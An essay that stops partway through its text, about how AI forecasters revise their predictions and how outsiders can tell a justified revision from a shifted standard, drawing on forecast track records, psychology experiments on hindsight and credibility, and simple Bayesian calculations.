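The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as human extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, while the concerned side gave 40 percent. Much of their dispute was about how soon and how suddenly things might go wrong.

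This study gives some defense to participants whom critics will accuse of moving the goalposts in 2030. If their estimates have barely changed by then, that is what they said would happen. This is honest, but outsiders who expect the next few years to settle the argument about catastrophe will probably be disappointed.

### Forecasters who mark their own work

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Tetlock's work gives a reason to be careful with stories like this. He asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them consider separate paths to each outcome, with different election and referendum results. Their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1. Foxes did worst, at 2.09, because they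 imagined each path so easily.

But a detailed story also makes many claims that can turn out false. *AI 2027* made predictions for 2025 that its forecasters graded in early 2026. They estimated that the measurable trends had moved at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. Averaging the individual predictions gave a more flattering 75 percent, but they rejected that figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than the rest. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the final takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing and staff to slow, they moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

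They graded their predictions without numbers more leniently, judging most of them to be on pace. One was that by late 2025 deployed AI systems would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. After Grok called itself MechaHitler, they listed the incident as a possible counterexample, but pointed to a footnote that excluded cases where users provoked the AI. The footnote was in the original, so they hadn't changed the prediction. As a reader noticed, the larger problem is that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong, whereas they could grade benchmark scores and revenue strictly.

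Their dates also moved later. *2025 in AI predictions* gives their rough median, as of April 2025, as 2028 for an AI that could do all the coding of a top company's best engineer. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Critics could fairly call this a delay, but it is also how a forecaster should respond to a year that went more slowly than expected. The forecasters also published their calculation.

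In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra decided that her January forecast of AI progress was too low. She works at METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities partly by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes about half the time. In January the record was about five hours. Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20 percent chance of exceeding 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours. As she explained in Planned Obsolescence, that measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. With ten months left in the year, she raised her forecast to over 100 hours, well outside her original range.

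Cotra's older work erred in the same direction. In a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world, she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, though she said this was the part she was least sure of. Scott Alexander later put the true figure at about 200 percent.

In August she reviewed ten other predictions from January. She had given five easier tasks about an 80 percent chance each and five harder ones about 20 percent, so she expected roughly five successes by December. In Planned Obsolescence she counted two clear successes, a Pokémon game and the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. AI had probably also made a passable visual novel, and she credited it "in spirit" with a publishable mathematics paper. She did not credit it with a coherent four-minute film. One of the AI models she used for grading had initially counted the film as done, but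 the best examples it could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She also assumed that AI had not yet planned a wedding, because she would have heard about the first one.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Her count roughly supports the lower figure. She expected five successes in twelve months, and four came in the first seven and a half, which is about 28 percent ahead of an even pace. With only ten tasks and two doubtful successes, this is weak evidence of any particular speed.

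Cotra also declined to raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes automatically. She explained that she had chosen these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Gary Marcus uses much the same argument to discount AI's success in mathematics. People see it as caution when Cotra makes it because they know she expects fast progress, but the argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it.

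### Who was too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd wrote that he had underestimated progress too. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. At the time, he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

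*2025 in AI predictions* seems to contradict Todd. It graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found ten of them wrong or probably wrong, nine because they expected too much. The anonymous AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. But the Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and *2025 in AI predictions* warns that people who make notable short-term forecasts tend to expect a lot. Todd looked at whole groups, including people who would never have posted a bold prediction. He also covered a different period, which runs through most of 2026. A critic can make either the enthusiasts or the skeptics look wrong by choosing whose forecasts to grade.

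Some of the enthusiasts' misses were also small. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar reward, during 2025. None did. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven, in November 2026, less than eleven months after McLau's deadline. "I was only off on the timing" is a weak excuse for a 60 percent forecast with a date, but anyone who had listened to McLau would have been far less surprised by the proof than someone who had trusted Metaculus, where the central estimate was still 2035.

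In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the professional forecaster de Neufville (2026) gives a good example of how to withdraw a prediction. In August 2026 he quoted his claim from a year earlier that top human forecasters still beat every language model at predicting politics and social events. He said the claim had probably been true at the time and explained which of his assumptions had failed. He had doubted that language models were good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but their solutions to open mathematical problems changed his mind. By then AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting contest. He now has an interest in praising such systems because he works with a company that builds them, but the contest results are public. Hubert Dreyfus had also said that he was only describing the programs of his day, but de Neufville went further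 by admitting that his explanation no longer held.

### Musk's next year

Elon Musk's AI forecasts have repeatedly moved to later dates. Marcus compared two of them, with deadlines at the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. Between those two, during 2025, Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". *2025 in AI predictions* rates his 2024 forecast "mostly false", though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge, and the AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. In August 2026, more than two years after that forecast, the predicted arrival was still a year or two away.

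Musk last changed his forecast before the "for sure" deadline had passed, as I. J. Good did in 1970, so he can't have missed that one yet. He also names a new date every time, which is more than many skeptics and pessimists do. But he gives his listeners only the new date and never goes back to the old ones, so naming dates earns him little credit. The *AI 2027* forecasters also pushed their dates later, but they published their earlier prediction, how far reality had fallen short of it, and how they got from the old dates to the new ones.

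Musk may still turn out to be less wrong than forecasters who are more polite. Todd suggests that anyone who heard a company leader promise something in six months, and assumed it would take six to eighteen, would have done pretty well. Musk made his first forecast in April 2024, about 20 months before its deadline. Tripling that wait, as the top of Todd's range does, would give him until the spring of 2029.

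## Experiments on shifting standards and on judging advisers who revise

Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong made more excuses than experts who had been right, but the two groups may have differed in many other ways. Psychologists can better isolate the causes by randomly assigning people to receive different information and comparing their answers. Most participants are ordinary people with no theory of their own to defend, and only some of the experiments involve AI.

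### What people value after reading about AI

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people who discussed the news seemed defensive and soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they suspected that people were changing their idea of what it means to be human. They ran five studies with 5,111 people and published them in 2023.

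Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They considered ten of them shared with AI, including using logic, using language and remembering things. They considered the other ten distinctively human, such as having a personality, holding beliefs and feeling love. About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings.

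Santoro and Monin named this result the AI effect, but people usually use that phrase to include downgrading the abilities that machines acquire, as critics did when they decided that chess takes no intelligence. Santoro and Monin had expected readers of the AI article to do this too, but in a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they reported that participants raised their ratings of the distinctive attributes without lowering their ratings of the shared ones. People who had just read that machines were getting good at logic still thought logic was as essential to being human as before.

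The experiment did not find a drop in the shared attributes, and it was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a large one. Psychologists often measure a difference between two groups with *Cohen's d*, which is the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. With about 400 people in each group, an experiment has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a $d$ of 0.2, which is usually considered small.

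Santoro and Monin also tested whether the rise could be explained by reading about anything humanlike, or by participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a *demand effect*). The rise appeared in each experiment, including one that only mentioned advances in AI. The researchers collected their data before ChatGPT came out, so their participants knew AI mostly from the news.

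Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found much the same pattern in an earlier set of studies, *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*. They first found that a Go champion's defeat by AI had threatened people's sense that rationality is distinctively human. They then reminded some participants of comparisons between humans and machines, and those participants were more inclined to treat qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human. Both teams drew on social identity theory, according to which people want their own groups to be distinct from others. When another group catches up in one quality, people can keep their group distinct by stressing a different one.

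### A drop that may come from the question

In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a Chinese team (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran three experiments with 920 people on *agency*, the capacity to think and act. In the first experiment, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how essential abilities such as planning, communication and thought are to humans. Those who had read about the impressive robots rated these abilities as less essential than the control group did ($d$ = 0.46) and less essential than the Roomba group did ($d$ = 0.59).

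Santoro and Monin are unlikely to have missed effects of this moderate size by chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies asked about abilities such as computation and detecting sounds, which people have long shared with machines and may never have considered very important to being human. This explanation covers at most some of the abilities, because the studies also asked about logic and language, which philosophers have called the essence of humanity for centuries.

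The rating scale used by Xu and colleagues offers a simpler explanation. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute is to being human, whereas Xu and colleagues asked whether an ability is more essential for robots or for humans, on a scale from 1 (robots) to 7 (humans). People who learn that ChatGPT plans well may move their answer toward robots because planning now seems important to robots too, even if they still think it just as important to humans. The average rating was 4.65 after reading about impressive robots and 5.20 after reading about the Roomba, so both groups still placed these abilities on the human side.

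The second experiment repeated the result and found no change in ratings of *experience*, the capacity to feel. Santoro and Monin's participants did put more weight on feelings, but the two findings may not conflict. Both groups in this experiment had read about robots, and both rated experience above 6 out of 7, which left little room for an increase.

Xu and colleagues also measured threat by asking participants whether the line between humans and machines was blurring. Reading about impressive robots lowered the agency rating by 0.42 points. By their own figures, this sense of threat accounted for only 0.082 points of that drop, or about a fifth, though they concluded that it explains the drop.

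In their third experiment, everyone read about progress in robots. Some then read that the robots' behavior was enough to establish humanlike agency. Others read that it wasn't, because the mechanisms behind it are fundamentally different from ours, as many commentators had argued about Deep Blue. The second group rated agency as more human, by 4.84 to 4.63 ($d$ of about 0.23). The difference is small, and the scale has the same problem as before, but the result makes sense. Someone who wants humans to remain special can either deny that a machine really thinks or decide that thinking was never what made us special, and doing one reduces the need to do the other.

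People don't always defend human uniqueness, though. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate how uniquely human agency and experience are, showed them answers from a language model, and asked again. The sample was 133 people recruited online, according to a summary of the paper by pilyoung, a developmental psychologist. The participants' second ratings were lower for both agency and experience, even though Santoro and Monin's participants had stressed feelings. They also rated their own capacities to act and feel more highly. Answering the same questions twice may itself have changed the ratings, but there is no sign here that people redefined what is uniquely human to exclude machines.

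In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when its label said that AI had made it. They also saw it as less creative and felt less awe, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. The difference in awe may be a double standard. The difference in perceived creativity is more defensible because, as Chollet pointed out about chess, the same work can be good evidence of an ability in a person and weak evidence of it in a machine. But no picture could change the mind of someone who is already certain that only humans can be creative.

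None of this shows a goalpost shift as defined here. Santoro and Monin's participants never said beforehand what would impress them, and they could rate love as more essential to being human without taking back anything they had said about logic. Their answers are more like those of skeptics who respond to a new result by bringing up another ability that AI lacks than like those of people who stop valuing an ability as soon as a machine has it.

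### Choosing criteria to suit the candidate

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's hiring study, *Constructed Criteria* (2005), came closer to the behavior that critics complain about. Participants evaluated a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or more formally educated. They tended to favor the man by deciding that the job required the qualifications he had, rather than by exaggerating those qualifications. Education mattered more to them when the man was educated than when he wasn't.

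Each of these participants could have given a respectable reason, since police chiefs benefit from both education and street experience. The bias is visible only when we compare people who saw different applicants, so someone who reads a single skeptic's reasons for dismissing a test can easily miss it.

In another experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the preference for the man disappeared. This is the best experimental argument for writing down terms in advance, as Alexander and Vitor did when they bet on five pictures. Still, these were small experiments about gender and jobs, and participants had to stick to their criteria for only one session, whereas a critic of AI may have to do so for ten years while everyone's idea of what is difficult changes.

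### Remembering the wrong forecast

People may also shift a standard because they misremember it. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had Israeli students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their estimates as accurately as they could. Like Tetlock's experts, the students generally showed hindsight bias: they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size of about $d = 0.39$.

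Nobody had accused these students of being wrong, and they had no reputation to defend. The same error could do a lot of damage to someone's reasoning about AI. Take a skeptic who is 80 percent confident in a theory that gives AI a 10 percent chance of passing some test this year, while the rival theory gives it 60 percent. If AI passes, his confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.40$$

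But suppose he remembers his theory as having given AI a 30 percent chance. With 0.3 in place of 0.1, his confidence in the theory falls only to about 0.67, so he still thinks it is probably right. His arithmetic is correct, and he could discover his mistake only from a written record of the 10 percent.

Hindsight bias also affects people who accuse someone of moving the goalposts. After AI passes a test, they will tend to remember the result as more predictable than it was, and wonder how anyone could have doubted it.

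### The flood that didn't come

For decades, people cited *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, as an example of believers ignoring a failed prediction. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, had announced that a great flood would come on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their assistants joined the group under false pretenses. They reported that when no flood came, believers who had waited together grew more committed and began eagerly looking for converts. Festinger explained this with *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. He argued that the believers couldn't deny that the night had passed without a flood, so they looked for comfort in persuading others.

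In 2025 Thomas Kelly disputed this story, which closely fits the accusation against risk pessimists. His paper, *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. According to Kelly, the group had been looking for converts well before the flood was due, and afterwards Martin recanted, the group fell apart and the recruiting stopped. He also found that the researchers had interfered a great deal. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

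Martin went on delivering messages from higher beings for decades under the name Sister Thedra, so she clearly kept some of her beliefs. But the book's argument depends on what the group did just after the prophecy failed, and the observers had helped cause that behavior. Even if Kelly is too harsh about the observers' honesty, the case is no longer good evidence of how believers behave when left alone. Tetlock's measurements of experts are much better evidence that people resist bad news about their theories.

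### How people judge advisers who were wrong

People who listen to a forecaster have to decide how much to trust him after he gets something wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. At first, people found a witness more credible if she was sure of everything than if she was unsure about a minor detail. After learning that she had got that detail wrong, they found her more credible if she had been unsure about it.

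In a further study the next year, Tenney, Barbara Spellman and Robert MacCoun concluded that a witness's credibility depends on whether she was justified in believing what she said. Encouragingly, this means people can excuse an error made for a good reason. The study used witnesses to a car accident, and most people know roughly what someone can see from a street corner. AI predictions are harder to judge this way, because few people know what a cognitive scientist in 2020 had good reason to expect from a larger language model.

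Pierre Vullioud and colleagues (2017) found a similar reversal in *Confidence as an Expression of Commitment*. Participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and a hesitant one, and were more likely to follow the confident one. After they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the hesitant adviser more. Vullioud and colleagues see confidence as a commitment that makes people more likely to listen to an adviser, but also makes the adviser lose more trust if the advice turns out wrong.

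In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun found that people gave confident but wrong advisers low marks for credibility when they could see how accurate the advisers had been. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's record. Checking a forecaster's record on AI means finding essays from years ago, and these results suggest that people are least likely to do this for the most confident forecasters, whose records most need checking.

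Advisers can also sound confident without saying anything that could turn out false. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney et al., 2019) compared people who expressed too much confidence in words with people who expressed it through their manner. Both made a better first impression than cautious people. After participants saw how the people they were judging had performed, they thought less of those who had made confident statements than of those who had been cautious. But they still preferred people who had only acted confident to cautious people, because those who had only acted confident could deny having claimed anything. By the same logic, a writer who dismisses AI for years without naming a task it will fail at may keep more of his reputation than one who names a task and a date, even though the second writer is more useful to readers.

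### Admitting a mistake

In all these experiments, the adviser was wrong and didn't respond. In real disputes, advisers usually do respond, either by admitting the mistake or by standing by what they said. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) studied this choice in *The Self-Presentational Consequences of Upholding One's Stance in Spite of the Evidence*. At a competition for entrepreneurs, most contestants didn't back down when challenged, though the investors were more impressed by those who did. In their experiments, observers thought that people who backed down when faced with evidence were more intelligent but less confident. Admitting an error can therefore help or hurt an adviser, depending on whether the audience cares more about intelligence or confidence.

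Admitting mistakes seems to help a scientist's reputation. In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek surveyed 4,786 American adults, along with students and researchers, about scientists whose findings others had failed to reproduce. Respondents cared more about how a scientist reacted to the failure than about whether the original finding was true. In *Disclose Your Flaws!* (2016), Friederike Hendriks and colleagues ran an experiment with an expert's science blog. Readers saw more integrity in the expert when he pointed out a flaw in his own work than when somebody else did, but the admission made him look less expert.

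Other studies suggest that changing course can hurt a person's reputation. *Staying the Course* (Charles Dorison and colleagues, 2022) found that people trusted decision makers who stuck with a failing course of action more than those who abandoned it. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Tamar Kreps and colleagues, 2017) found that leaders who changed their minds looked more hypocritical if they had first presented their position as a moral one. Many people on both sides of the argument over AI risk present their positions as moral ones, so they may look more hypocritical when they revise them than a forecaster who only ever talked about probabilities.

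These experiments mostly compare people who admit a change with people who refuse to change. Someone who moves the goalposts does neither, and so avoids looking stubborn or inconsistent, as long as his audience doesn't know what he said before.

### Allies and opponents

When people do see both statements, they judge them partly by whose side the speaker is on. Before the 2004 American presidential election, Drew Westen and colleagues showed 30 committed Democrats and Republicans pairs of contradictory statements attributed to George W. Bush, John Kerry and politically neutral figures. Each side saw more contradiction in the opposing candidate's statements than in its own candidate's (*Neural Bases of Motivated Reasoning*, 2006). The study was small and the participants were strong partisans, but they disagreed about whether the statements conflicted even with the quotations in front of them.

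People are also more forgiving when an ally changes. Observers can more easily suppose that a person has reformed if he does something and later speaks out against it than if he speaks out first and then does it. In *Order of Actions Mitigates Hypocrisy Judgments for Ingroup More Than Outgroup Members* (2014), Jamie Barden and colleagues found that observers were readier to suppose this of members of their own group. Followers of a risk pessimist may likewise see his change of view as growth while his critics see it as an excuse, even when both have read the same two essays.

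People can judge an argument much better when they ignore whose side the speaker is on. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) had people solve logic problems and write down their reasons. The researchers later showed each person one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. About half didn't notice it was their own, and more than half of those rejected it. They were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones, so they weren't just being contrary. A reader judging an ally's excuse could try imagining that an opponent had made it.

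No study has tested whether lay readers can tell a justified revision from a goalpost shift about AI. Researchers could show people a dated prediction, the result and what the forecaster said next, varying one thing at a time, such as whether the forecaster admits the change, voiced the same doubt before the result, or shares the reader's view of AI. They would need to count false accusations as well as correct ones, because a reader who suspects everyone will catch every goalpost shift. They would also need cases where it is known whether the revision was justified. Claims that a model had seen the test questions in training would be a good place to start, because researchers can check them by testing the model on new questions.

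## What an outsider can check and how much a detected revision tells

Nobody has tested whether lay readers can spot a goalpost shift, but philosophers since Plato have asked how laypeople should choose between experts. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of his own worth relying on. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and ratings from colleagues, signs of bias, and track records. He thought track records might be the best evidence.

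To use a track record, though, the novice has to judge whether the experts' past answers were right, which seems to require the knowledge he lacks. Goldman's solution was that a question can be hard at one time and easy later. His example was whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, only someone who knew astronomy could answer that, but on the day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. If the same person keeps getting such questions right, a novice can infer that she knows something other people don't, without learning what it is. The inference is strongest when a question has many possible answers, such as which of thousands of medicines will cure a patient, because a lucky guess is then very unlikely.

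Only some predictions about AI become easy to check in this way. In 1997 anyone could see that a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but nobody could look up whether winning at chess takes general intelligence. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that this is normal in lasting disputes. Each side says that the other's successes are made up or irrelevant, and judging who is right takes expertise. In his example, when a mechanic replaces your brake pads, you can tell that the new ones work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, anyone could see that o3 had solved most of Chollet's first set of puzzles, but not whether solving them required reasoning.

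Levy also suspects that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute is over. This seems too pessimistic about AI, where many records are easy to read but tedious to collect. People repeated Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast for decades before Muehlhauser read it in context, which didn't require settling any technical question.

Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful than Levy. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily work out which scientists to trust about global warming. Cormick and Edelsztein, in *Scratching where it doesn't itch*, explain that she considers experts' qualifications, their honesty, and whether they respond to evidence and arguments against them. One bad sign is taking a claim to the public before other scientists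 have reviewed it. Another is *dialogic irrationality*, her term for repeating a claim without answering attempts to refute it. Suppose a man denies that any fossils show animals in transition between species. A paleontologist gives him a detailed list of the steps in whale evolution, and he repeats his denial. A listener who knows nothing about whales can still tell that he hasn't answered.

### The expert who always has an answer

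A goalpost shift doesn't quite match Anderson's description. If the man, on hearing about the whales, said he only ever meant fossils linking much larger groups of animals, he would be moving the goalposts. But he would also have stopped repeating the refuted claim and replied to the paleontologist, so he would no longer look irrational in Anderson's sense.

Someone who is willing to change his standard after every result may do well by one of Goldman's tests, because he will always have another rebuttal. Goldman suggested that if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman did warn that quick, smooth replies can come from skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses.

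The shift is closer to what Anderson counts as dishonesty, which includes presenting only the evidence that suits one's conclusion. Someone who conceals his old standard withholds what his audience needs to judge the new one. To notice this, listeners have to compare what he says now with what he said before, because watching him argue with an opponent won't reveal it.

Anderson also advises accepting the consensus of trustworthy experts, and suspending judgment until there is one. Experts have not reached a consensus on the risk of catastrophe from AI, so following this advice means suspending judgment for now. Credentials don't help much either, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and disagree about whether advanced AI threatens humanity.

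Cormick and Edelsztein argue that Anderson's method suits global warming because people who deny it usually say that scientists disagree, which anyone can check. It fails with people who believe the earth is flat, because they accept that scientists agree but think the agreement comes from a massive deception. People who resist news about AI differ in a similar way. An outsider could look up whether proof checkers had accepted the Riemann proof, but not whether Gary Marcus was right to discount its significance.

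### What one detection is worth

Some invented numbers show how much an outsider learns by catching someone. Suppose that 40 percent of commentators are unreliable, meaning that they generally reason badly about AI. After a prediction fails, 60 percent of the unreliable ones silently move the goalposts. So do 25 percent of the reliable ones, who also have pride and imperfect memories. If an outsider is certain that a commentator has done this, the probability that the commentator is unreliable rises from 0.40 to

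$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.25} \approx 0.62$$

That is a substantial rise, but more than a third of the people caught this way would be reliable. Tetlock found that less accurate experts made more excuses, which is a reason to think the 60 percent should be higher than the 25 percent, but his finding doesn't establish either figure for commentators on AI.

Real outsiders also make mistakes. Suppose this one notices 80 percent of real shifts, but also thinks he sees a shift in 30 percent of the cases where there wasn't one. He will then accuse an unreliable commentator with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$, and a reliable one with probability $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.425$. After he thinks he has caught someone, the probability that the person is unreliable should be

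$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.60}{0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.425} \approx 0.48$$

So a discovery that may feel conclusive should move his estimate by only about eight points, and 37 percent of his accusations will be false. If he looks and finds nothing, the probability should fall to about 0.32. Finding nothing is therefore about as informative as finding something, though people are much less likely to mention it.

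The outsider would learn more from each accusation if he made fewer of them. If he noticed only half of the real shifts but made a false accusation in just 5 percent of the other cases, an accusation would raise the probability of a real shift to about 0.57.

If each miss is a new test of the commentator, two certain shifts raise the probability to about 0.79, as do five of the error-prone accusations, provided the five are independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his credibility. Similarly, if five people accuse a skeptic of moving the goalposts and all took their quotations from the same thread, the outsider has only one accusation to consider.

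### Where false alarms come from

Opponents often choose the quotations that outsiders check. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, sorts forecasts into false and open, with no category for those that came true. Its entry for Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast doesn't mention that Minsky denied making it. It quotes Simon's twenty-year forecast without the context that made it less sweeping. I. J. Good said in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, and the site counts this as false. Good was claiming only better than even odds, so one miss is weak evidence that he judged them badly. Readers who compare these entries with what the three men said later could easily conclude, wrongly, that the men had retreated.

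The AI Forecast Ledger is fairer because it also records successes and links to its evidence. But all four misses it had recorded by September 2026 were forecasts of rapid progress, such as the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Someone using it to compare enthusiasts with skeptics would learn much more about the enthusiasts' mistakes.

When people delete posts, they can hide a shift in their position, but they can also hide earlier doubts that would have cleared them. Marcus's essays from 2024 show that he had already made his point about fields where computers can check the answers, but anyone who read only his November 2026 essay on the Riemann proof might have thought he had just invented it. Authors can also change a page without telling anyone. Marcus's essay about Elon Musk's predictions was last modified on September 3, 2026, the day after he published it, according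 to the page's metadata. The change was probably trivial, but readers can't tell what it was from the current page.

Outsiders can also go wrong by treating a group as one person, as when they blame today's skeptics for what AI's founders said about chess. A less obvious mistake is to credit someone with a standard that only another person had stated in advance. If ten skeptics each name a different task that AI won't be able to do, and AI then does nine of them, all ten can say that the tenth task was the important one. All ten can also cite a text from before the results, though only one of them wrote it. Similarly, someone who first demanded an intelligible proof in November 2026 could cite what William Thurston wrote in 1994. The date shows that Thurston didn't invent the standard after seeing the result, but it doesn't show what the person quoting him used to think.

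It is hardest to judge whether a new reason is independent of the unwelcome result. For example, people who have spent their careers on AI disagree about whether success in mathematics will carry over to medicine, where checking an answer can take years. An outsider who announces the answer is doing what Levy warns against. He can still check whether the person applied the same reason to results he liked, or objected to a test only after a machine had passed it. If that doesn't settle the matter, the outsider should say he doesn't know, because guessing here will cause many of his false alarms.

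### Who gets caught

An outsider can detect moved goalposts only when the original prediction was definite. Musk names years and Marcus has named tasks, so their later claims can be compared with their earlier ones. If a columnist writes that AI is overhyped, or that it will change everything sooner than you think, readers have no definite claim to compare with the next column.

An outsider who reasoned correctly wouldn't think worse of people for making definite predictions. In the invented example, the probability that a commentator is unreliable rises to 0.48 if the outsider thinks he sees a shift and falls to 0.32 if he doesn't, so the average stays at 0.40. But people post accusations far more often than praise for handling a failed prediction well. Readers who see only the accusations will think worse of nearly everyone who makes forecasts, and forecasters will learn to be vague.

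In a column for Project Syndicate, Tetlock described two views on whether the media correct this. Optimists say experts compete for the attention of selective newspapers and broadcasters, so those with poor records soon disappear. Skeptics say the media care more about pleasing their audience than about reasoned debate, so famous experts could be worse than obscure ones. Tetlock found that famous experts forecast somewhat less accurately, which favors the skeptics.

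Outsiders should give people credit for making dated predictions at all. Suppose half of reliable commentators make them, but only a quarter of unreliable ones do. Making one then lowers the probability that a commentator is unreliable from 0.40 to 0.25, while making none raises it to 0.50. If a forecaster then misses and the error-prone outsider thinks he sees a shift, the apparent shift raises the probability that the forecaster is unreliable only to about 0.32. The miss itself would also count against him, but it would have to be more than twice as likely to come from an unreliable forecaster as from a reliable one before he looked as bad as a colleague who had predicted nothing.

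Marcus deserves some of this credit. When Musk said in 2022 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, Marcus offered to bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) then described the terms in Fortune, with five tasks including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) labeled some of his predictions as high confidence, so that readers could check whether his confidence was justified.

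Readers can admire Marcus for saying things that could turn out false and still fault him for being too sure of some of them. In July 2024 he forecast that generative AI would soon "flame out." That was a bad forecast, but it was clear enough to criticize, which makes it more useful than a vague warning about hype. A reader who gives him only one grade can't credit him for clarity and also mark him down for overconfidence.

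High scores need checking too. Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. One of them was that AGI wouldn't arrive that year, which most people would have predicted. If anyone could have seen that each of the seventeen was about 94 percent likely, a person with no special insight would also expect to get sixteen right. Marcus also scored the predictions himself, and some of the outcomes he lists, such as GPT-5 being "underwhelming", are matters of taste. People's interests can affect such judgments even when they aren't lying. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of studies sponsored by drug companies.

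### A short procedure

An outsider who wants to check an accusation can do the following without any technical knowledge:

1. Find the earlier statement where the person published it. Note the date, and read what comes before and after the quoted sentence. If you can find it only in an opponent's post, don't accuse anyone yet.
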